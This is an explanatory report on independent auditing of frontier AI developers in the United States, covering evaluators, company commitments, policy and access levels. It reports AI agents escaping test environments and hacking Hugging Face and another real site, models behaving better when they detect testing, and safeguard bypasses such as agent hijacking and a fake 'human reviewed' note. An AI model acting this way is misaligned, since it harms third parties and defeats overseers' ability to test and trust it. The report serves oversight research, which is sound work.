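# Outside oversight of frontier AI in the United States, and why auditors struggle to get access

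## What outside oversight of frontier AI means and how much of it exists

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The handful of companies that train these systems also test them for dangerous abilities, decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, and report the results, usually in a document called a system card released with the model. Outside oversight means that someone independent of the company checks this work. In the United States, this oversight depends almost entirely on the developer's consent. The developer chooses which outsiders can examine its work, how deeply, and often what they can publish.

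### Testing a model and auditing a company

People in the field use the words evaluation, assessment and audit loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with more than forty authors, gives the most careful definitions. It counts a system as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best available system on a broad set of general benchmarks. Lawmakers more often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and a common threshold is 10^26. Capability is a better indicator of risk, but a compute threshold is easier to administer and more predictable for companies. The proposal defines a developer as a company that trains a frontier system or substantially extends one, for instance by training it further. Firms that only build products on somebody else's model don't count as developers, and the proposal doesn't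 cover them.

An evaluation is a test or analysis of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as the amount of compute a company says it used. An audit includes both evaluation and verification. A qualified outsider systematically checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using information that is not public. An outside evaluator is any person or organization independent of the developer that tests its systems or reviews its practices, whether or not the work amounts to an audit.

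To test whether a model could help an intruder break into a corporate network, an evaluator gives it hacking tasks and records how many it completes. An auditor of the company also examines who may use the model internally before release, whether monitoring covers all of those uses, who can stop a launch, and how well the company guards the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. No amount of testing the model would answer these questions. Brundage and colleagues compare auditing an AI company to financial auditing, in which management prepares the financial statements and an auditor checks both the statements and the internal controls behind them. On that view, a system card is like a financial statement that has not yet been audited.

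Companies have tended to mean the narrower activity. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), OpenAI defined third-party assessments as "evaluations conducted on frontier models". In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the deeper kind of work, but its point about timing still holds.

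### Who the evaluators are

Four organizations come up often in discussions of outside oversight. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own, and has begun to review companies' risk reports. Apollo Research studies deception, especially whether a model would secretly work against its developers. Transluce favours methods that examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, a team made up of Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt and two METR staff members examined the Hugging Face breach. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, call this the only external investigation of the breach.

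Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, spent seven years at OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched a think tank, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to develop standards for audits and push for their adoption. AI companies "kind of write their own rules," he said in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). AVERI does not intend to become an audit firm, although Brundage mentions plans for some pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*.

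Two government bodies also test models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a unit of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is its British counterpart. OpenAI describes its agreements with both as voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

The organizations that provide outside oversight are small compared with the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full time on frontier AI safety. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. UK AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and CAISI had substantially less.

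### Practice at the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the state of third-party assessment in December 2025 in seven areas: reporting, access, rigour, standardisation, continuous monitoring, scope, and scale together with independence. They concluded that auditing as they define it did not yet exist, but that more limited assessment did and was growing. Their evidence calls for some care, because they relied on their own experience where they found no published source, and several of them work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce. People at these organisations know first-hand how assessments are run, but they also have reason to want more of them.

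Reporting on outside evaluations was sparse. Some system cards named the outside evaluators, while others mentioned them only in general terms and didn't explain how they had worked. Google DeepMind often referred to third-party assessment without naming the organisations. According to some analyses cited in the survey, reporting quality had declined over time.

Most evaluators had only black-box access, meaning that they could send a model inputs and read its outputs, as an ordinary user does. Companies that gave them access before launch rarely did so more than a few weeks ahead. CAISI, UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research had all taken part in pilots that went further, but the reported additions were limited to some non-public documents, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before answering), variants of the model that do not refuse harmful requests, private company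 attestations to specific claims, and one staff interview. Training data and model internals remained almost entirely inaccessible.

Some of this had become more routine by the following summer. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the raw chain of thought, a "railfree" variant of the model, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. But METR still reached the model through an API, the interface that outside software uses to send it requests. This was also a single engagement with one of the more open developers, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

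Lack of time may have limited the rigour of outside assessments the most. Assessors rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days, whereas aviation certification takes months. They also had a fraction of the developers' staff and computing budget. The testing methods have weaknesses too. Benchmark questions end up in training data, so a model may have been trained on the answers. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its failures, depends on the attackers' skill. Even a well-run test gives only a lower bound on how badly a system can behave, because it may miss worse behaviour. Few companies or evaluators published a substantive threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and how. Without one, readers can hardly judge whether the tests covered the relevant dangers.

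Developers were also hard to compare, because almost every evaluation ran under its own confidential contract, and evaluators used different scoring rules and disagreed on what counted as a dangerous capability. The survey did record some progress towards common standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had issued initial best practices. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which published a first common standard, AEF-1. AVERI staff helped to write it, and Brundage rates it as an early "bronze standard".

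The findings also went out of date quickly. Developers often changed their models and the surrounding software after release without giving evaluators a chance to reassess them. An assessment from the spring might not have described the product people were using in the autumn, and outsiders had limited means of checking.

Nearly all the outside work examined models' capabilities in biology, chemistry, cyberattack and nuclear matters and, increasingly, their tendency to deceive. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Evaluators typically could not see a company's governance structures or the systems it used only internally. One partial exception was METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined the company's methodology, test results and descriptions of safeguards.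 Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

Participation was voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, Google DeepMind disclosed less about its own, and practice at Meta, Mistral and xAI varied more. The survey identified no third-party testing of a Chinese system before release. Independence was weak because an evaluator that hopes to see the next model has reason to avoid offending the company that owns it. The survey documents no case of an evaluator softening a finding, but companies can control what evaluators publish. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, opens with a note that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the text.

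The survey also cannot include engagements that neither party has disclosed, so there is probably somewhat more outside testing than it documents. Undisclosed testing may help a developer fix faults, but it gives the public no basis for trust.

### What developers have committed to on paper

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, a group of developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which are company policies for identifying and containing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one by then against 65 criteria, including one on external audit. The researchers, from a group called SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

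The researchers used a checklist to score each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the matter, 50% means it covers the matter moderately well but with important gaps, and 90% means it covers the matter comprehensively. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher initially scored the governance criteria, which include audit, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

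| Developer | External audit score | What the framework contained |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Annual external audits of compliance with the framework, plus outside expert advice on capabilities and safeguards |
| Anthropic | 75% | A third-party compliance review about once a year, confined to procedure |
| OpenAI | 50% | Third-party validation of security controls and stress tests of safeguards, but no audit of adherence to the framework |
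| Google DeepMind | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise, with no audit commitment |
| Meta | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise, with no audit commitment |
| xAI | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise, with levels of access for reviewers but no audit commitment |

These percentages grade the text of each company's framework, so Anthropic's 75% does not mean that outsiders check three quarters of what the company does. Its framework restricted the annual review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had followed its steps without judging whether the safeguards worked. G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, got the top mark, which no American developer matched, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

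The researchers checked whether each commitment existed and did not judge its quality. A company could score well by promising an audit, then hire an auditor with too little expertise or independence. The researchers also did not examine what companies actually did, which can fall short of their written commitments or exceed them. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card) despite a commitment to share evaluation results. OpenAI received a middling 50% for audit but came first in risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), partly because of its varied engagement with external testing. The scores are more informative where they show that the whole industry lacks a commitment. All twelve companies received 0% for a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference or suppression.

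The table is a record of 2025 and not a ranking for late 2026, because companies have continued to change their documents. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 with third-party evaluation as a core element, according to a secondhand report by Blockchain News, but the report doesn't make clear how the new document relates to the one that scored 50%. These changes may not be improvements, since the researchers found that some companies had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

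### The position in December 2026

Two major AI developers backed outside scrutiny in the months after the Hugging Face breach. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators and give them the same access as an employee. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer's offices and systems over a long period. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research plans to place six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce plans a six-week exercise, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

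Safety researchers objected that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but thought they still fell short of the pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

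The federal government encouraged outside checks but did not require them. Semafor reported in August that the White House had completed a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. On 3 December, officials met with six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

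Goyal and colleagues noted on 25 November that audit requirements existed in Congress only as proposals. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers, and it had bipartisan sponsors and OpenAI's backing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). At the beginning of December 2026, Congress had not passed it, and no federal law prohibited developers from turning auditors away.

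## The argument for independent scrutiny and the objections to it

Because outside scrutiny is voluntary, its supporters have to persuade companies and legislators that it is worthwhile. They argue that developers know far more about their systems than anyone else does, and that developers gain from moving quickly and from favourable test results. Publishing more information would not close the gap in knowledge, they say, because some facts should stay secret and others need an expert to interpret them. They add that tests of public products reveal little about the models a company uses only internally, and that people outside the company bear much of the harm when something goes wrong. Supporters conclude that someone independent should look inside the company and report what they find.

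### Evidence for the premises

Few people dispute that developers know more about their models than outside evaluators, most of whom have only black-box access. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, adds that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. She writes that most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them.

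Developers' knowledge is also limited. Brundage and colleagues argue that members of a close-knit team can fall into groupthink and keep their doubts to themselves, and that developers cannot fully anticipate the risks their systems create for others. If they are right, outside scrutiny would be useful even to an entirely honest company.

The commercial incentives are also plain. In his September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that they can spur "a race to the bottom" and make the risks more acute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. There is less evidence on how often these incentives have changed a safety decision. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early, but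 rely heavily on examples from other industries where companies checked their own work and failed.

Some secrecy is legitimate because a detailed account of a model's safeguards, or of how the model could help someone build a biological weapon, would help an attacker. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* accepts this but distinguishes between protecting dangerous details and protecting a company from embarrassment. Outsiders can judge which of the two a company is doing if they see the details, but usually not from the published version alone.

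The other part concerns expertise. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means harmful actions the model takes against its developers' intentions. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A general reader could hardly have recognized that the conclusion was sound but some of the steps supporting it were weak. The review supports the claim about expertise more directly than the claim about secrecy.

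There is good evidence that public products do not reveal every risk. Developers may keep a dangerous system for internal use, or offer a version with fewer safeguards only to selected customers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public material on whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the company, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research also spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch for misbehaviour by its models internally, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, which ordinary ChatGPT users could not have found.

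Whether outsiders bear much of the harm depends on the kind of harm. The Hugging Face breach injured a company that had no part in OpenAI's test. But the larger dangers that supporters cite, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI, are forecasts. In May 2025, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and the most prominent critic of mandatory oversight, called them legitimate worries but said they were "being hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). He still described the mood as a panic in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The breaches of 2026 weaken his point as it applies to hacking, but they do not establish how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks one very unlikely can accept all the other premises and still want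 only light scrutiny.

Even if all five premises are true, they establish only that a gap exists. Supporters rely on a few documented cases and on comparisons with other industries to show that outsiders can close the gap.

### Faults that outside testers found

The best-documented cases come from the government institutes CAISI and UK AISI. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product after release. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads take over its behaviour, and the combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances an attacker could have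 controlled the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning text of the models that monitor conversations. UK AISI attacked the prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testing resumed. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, some on universal jailbreaks (techniques that defeat a safeguard across a wide range of harmful requests) and others on configuration errors that let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. By the end, UK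 AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger, and finding a universal attack took sophisticated methods that would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

Both institutes also tested Anthropic's classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations with its Claude models for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists weaknesses the institutes found before and after release. In early versions, adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the text bypassed the classifier entirely. Anthropic patched that flaw. Another attack encoded harmful exchanges so that standard detection methods missed them. Anthropic responded by redesigning the architecture of its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

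Private testers have found faults as well. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks through the company's network of testers. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and VentureBeat reports that the company used the findings to make fixes before launch.

Almost all of this information comes from the developers. NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that CAISI's work led to security improvements but refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the details. Nobody has published an estimate of how many faults the outsiders missed, or how many the companies would have found on their own. Some of the faults might never have mattered in practice, since UK AISI had access that no real attacker would have. Still, the cases show that skilled outsiders with good access can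 find serious problems that a well-funded developer has overlooked. The cases concern technical safeguards, so they offer little evidence on whether an audit of a company's governance or safety culture would be as productive.

### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

Supporters of audits often point to medicine. Brundage and colleagues note that drugs did not need approval before sale until after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people. After the thalidomide tragedy of 1957 to 1961, drug makers also had to show that their products worked. Hatheway cites the modern drug approval system as proof that society does not let companies in high-stakes industries evaluate their own risks.

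Drug companies still run clinical trials of their own products, but they follow rules set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency decides whether a drug may go on sale. Drug regulation is therefore a precedent for government licensing. Under most proposals for AI audits, the auditor would report its findings and the developer would still decide whether to release the model. Someone who finds the drug comparison convincing has reason to want more than an audit.

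The Boeing 737 MAX is a different kind of example, because aircraft already needed official certification. Brundage and colleagues treat its crashes as a warning about excessive self-certification, in which the authorities deferred too much to the manufacturer and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. The case shows how oversight can fail while all the formal requirements remain in place, and it is most relevant to AI audits that accept a developer's own assurances as evidence.

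Aviation also shows that an industry may ask for oversight before a disaster forces it. Aviation leaders pushed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. But those standards rose sharply only after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956.

These comparisons make the case for oversight plausible, but they cannot show that it would work for AI. A drug or an aircraft design changes little after approval, whereas an AI developer may alter its system within days of an audit. AI auditors also lack the established ways to measure safety that drug and aircraft regulators have.

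### Immature methods and false assurance

The most technical objection is that auditors lack reliable methods. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user seemed to work at an AI company. If models behave better with apparent experts, auditors may not see the behaviour that ordinary users see. Newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognised the user, as older ones sometimes did. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

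Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt doubts that random samples of ordinary use would reveal new problems before they cause harm. Chiodo also says that a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to staff. He thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which few outside organisations could manage.

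Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They say that nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of their two highest assurance levels, and that only the highest would rule out significant deception by the company. They propose that each audit state how much confidence it justifies. Developers face the same difficulty with their own tests, so immature methods are no reason to prefer an internal evaluation to an external one. The organisational parts of an audit need no new science. The objection is therefore much stronger against certifying that a model is safe than against reporting what an auditor checked.

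But people may read such a report as a certificate. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a developer that hires a firm for a narrow review and receives a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and state what they left out. Her company sells AI assurance, so stricter qualifications for assessors could bring it business. But a similar misunderstanding occurs in financial auditing, where the public expects auditors to catch every fraud.

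Critics who want stronger oversight worry that weak audits will make companies look safer than they are. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for keeping the final say over much of what its four assessors would examine and for giving each of them different terms. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo agrees that auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it harder to criticise them. But he also wants auditors to spend their time with staff, which would be hard to do without forming some relationships.

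Supporters of scrutiny disagree about whether a legal mandate would help. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, fears that companies will use voluntary tests as a show to reassure the public, and believes strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only to comply with a law. An assessor may then struggle to win support for deeper changes. Both give their views in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Both could be right, since a mandate can raise standards at the worst companies and still make the better ones less open. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that evaluators share their results so that their peers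 can judge the work, which would help with or without a mandate.

### Theft and accidents during testing

Anyone with access to a model's weights or unpublished safety documents could leak them or lose them to a hacker. Developers cite this risk to justify limiting access. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research, for example, lets OpenAI withhold information because of security risks or to protect its intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues respond that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. An AI developer could show the most sensitive items to a few auditors, on its own premises and under a tight confidentiality agreement.

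Cryptographic and other secure computing methods might reduce the risk further by letting an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets. Trials so far have been very limited. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a 2024 demonstration by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, with Anthropic and UK AISI. It used GPT-2, an old and small model, instead of a frontier system, and five rows of a public biology dataset instead of a secret benchmark. A later collaboration involving Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite published its method but no score. Neither trial shows that the technique works for a full audit of a frontier model, so preventing theft still depends mostly on locked rooms and contracts.

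Testing can also cause damage. In July 2026 UK AISI gave models live internet access during a hacking exercise, with some safeguards switched off, and found 19 events in which the models exceeded the intended limits. OpenAI (2026) reports that two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol model and the rest another company's models. In a separate exercise by the testing firm Irregular, a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated environment to the internet. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that site.

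Outside evaluators ran these tests, so independence doesn't guarantee competence. But the Hugging Face breach began in one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Anyone who tests dangerous abilities needs secure environments and clear rules for stopping a test, whether or not they work for the developer. Excluding outsiders would remove only some of the risk, along with the people most likely to report an accident that a company would prefer to keep quiet.

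### Cost, delay and ideology

Sacks makes a broader case against compulsory testing. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for an industry body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. He attributed the proposal to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and called it a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices known for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China moved ahead and the largest companies captured the regulator. An expensive system may protect the large firms it was meant to restrain, because they can pay for compliance more easily than new competitors can.

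The objection is strongest against a regime in which every model needs official approval before release. An auditor who reviews a company's practices during the year and cannot block a release creates no queue for approval. Brundage and colleagues would also exempt startups that only build on another company's model. For frontier developers, they recommend the lowest assurance level as a baseline and the next level as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. They concede that an audit will always have some cost and that voluntary audits may put responsible developers at a disadvantage. That disadvantage is a reason to make audits universal, but doing so would again burden smaller frontier developers. Desai, who supports audits, also warns that smaller firms could find assurance too expensive, and wants requirements to match the risk.

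Supporters add that audits could pay for themselves by increasing trust. Hatheway cites a global survey by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI, but the survey doesn't show that audits would increase trust. Brundage expects large corporate customers and insurers to demand audits before they buy AI systems or cover the risks, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. If enough of them do, developers will have a commercial reason to pay for audits without a government mandate.

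Another objection concerns the auditors' beliefs and personal ties. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a partisan opinion article, argues that METR is not independent because several of its people have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can for the world as a whole and has long worried about AI. The article also points to personal links between METR's circle and Anthropic's leadership. In September 2026, Sacks similarly complained that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026).

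Personal and financial ties matter in any audit, and readers are entitled to know about them. Shared beliefs can also influence which dangers an evaluator looks for. But The Blaze does not identify any METR finding distorted by these ties, and METR publicly faulted Anthropic's reasoning in its criticism of the Opus 4.6 report. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships and requiring a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking companies to admit several evaluation groups on equal terms. Using several groups would reduce the influence of any one group's outlook, unless they all came from the same circle.

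### Liability or government testing instead

Sacks would rely on the courts and the market. In his September post, he argued that AI companies already face enormous product-liability claims if their systems enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers punish companies for unpredictable models. He added that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission if they thought their unreleased models were dangerous. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe had already chosen to use product liability to discipline AI, and that its strict rules were due to start on 9 December 2026.

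Liability has an advantage over audits, because the company pays for actual harm and can choose the cheapest way to prevent it. But courts act after the damage, and an injured person may have trouble proving what happened inside a company that controls all the records. A large enough disaster could also exceed what any company can pay. Liability is therefore a poor substitute for audits in the cases that most worry supporters of audits, although the two can work together. Brundage and colleagues point out that the legal standard of reasonable care for frontier AI is unsettled, and that a credible audit could help show whether a company met it. Audits could also give insurers the data they need to price a risk that some now refuse to cover.

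Other critics accept the need for outside testing but disagree about who should do it. Hatheway doubts that current government testing is independent. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, concentrates on national security and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She would prefer a network of university and nonprofit institutes with their own computing resources and stable public or philanthropic funding. Brundage and colleagues say most governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and to keep up with the technology. They also think it unwise to give one institution so much power over AI.

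The testing record complicates their argument, because the most detailed accounts of faults found and fixed come from the government institutes. CAISI and UK AISI have the skill to find serious flaws, but a series of security tests requires fewer people than continuous review of several large companies. Brundage and colleagues favour a division of labour like that in financial auditing. Private auditors would examine the companies, while public authorities would set minimum standards for independence and competence, supervise the auditors and penalise negligent or misleading work.

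## What an auditor needs to see

An auditor's conclusions are limited by the evidence the developer provides, whether the auditor is a private firm or a public body. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* when outside audits of leading systems consisted almost entirely of sending prompts and reading the replies. They argued that such audits miss serious faults, and that auditors also need to examine the model's internals and the records of its development. Later work on access builds on this argument. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a detailed list of the access a developer could grant. Stephen Casper worked on both papers, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

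Both papers sort access by depth. Grey-box access adds some intermediate information, such as word probabilities, to what black-box access provides. White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for other things an auditor might want, such as training data and internal test reports.

### Outputs only

An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can answer one question well, which is whether somebody can make the model do a particular harmful thing. A single success is enough to show that they can. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives evidence about the specific system and works the same way whatever the model's design.

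A test that finds no problem is much harder to interpret than one that does. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends partly on which ones they think of and consider relevant. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Outputs also don't show whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. Charnock and colleagues note that auditors who get no access before release have to test the public product, whose guardrails hide what the underlying model can do, and that caps on the number of requests may leave too few trials for a statistical conclusion.

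Even this access carries some risk for the developer. A rival can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. In 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models in this way. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a taskforce report for the British defence think tank RUSI, rates the risk of theft through queries as medium and the risk of queries leading to a way around the safeguards as high. The ratings come from expert workshops and published research, not from counts of incidents during audits.

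### How many trials rule out a rare failure

Suppose an auditor runs n trials and sees no failure. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n.

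After 300 trials without a failure, an auditor can exclude a failure rate above about 1%. Excluding a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. An auditor may well need that precision, because a product that handles ten million requests a day and fails once in 10,000 would fail 1,000 times a day. Thirty thousand short questions are easy to run, but if each trial is a hacking exercise that takes an AI agent an hour, a single copy of the model would need more than three years to finish them.

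The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the use the auditor cares about. Thirty thousand requests about chemistry put no bound on how often the model fails on requests about biology. A more serious problem arises if the model can detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, because it may then behave differently outside the tests.

Suppose a model recognises a share d of the tests and always behaves well in those, but fails at rate r in the remaining tests and in ordinary use. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − d) × r. Because n clean trials bound only that product, the bound on r is 3 / (n × (1 − d)). If the model recognises 90% of the tests, 30,000 clean trials rule out only values of r above 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the trials put no bound on r. The auditor usually doesn't know d, and more trials of the same kind won't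 reveal it.

Apollo Research has already raised this concern about the low rates of deception in its tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Transluce found only small average effects in its experiments on apparent users, but these could hide a large change in rare failures.

Cen and Alur wrote in 2024 that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That holds when the input and circumstances in practice are identical to those in the test. Artificial tests rarely reproduce both, so auditors have reason to look for other kinds of evidence.

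### Word probabilities and reasoning traces

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before choosing each token, it assigns a probability to every possible one. An auditor who can see these probabilities can tell how close the model came to giving a different answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for a step in making a toxin, and the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. The auditor learns this from one query instead of estimating it from many samples. Charnock and colleagues expect token probabilities to be especially useful when time is short, because evaluators need fewer samples to get a statistically significant result. The method helps less with long answers, since a model could word a dangerous plan in many different ways.

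Outsiders can also use token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, as Nicholas Carlini and others did in research cited by Charnock and colleagues. Developers have sometimes accepted this risk. OpenAI, for example, has let outsiders see token probabilities in the past.

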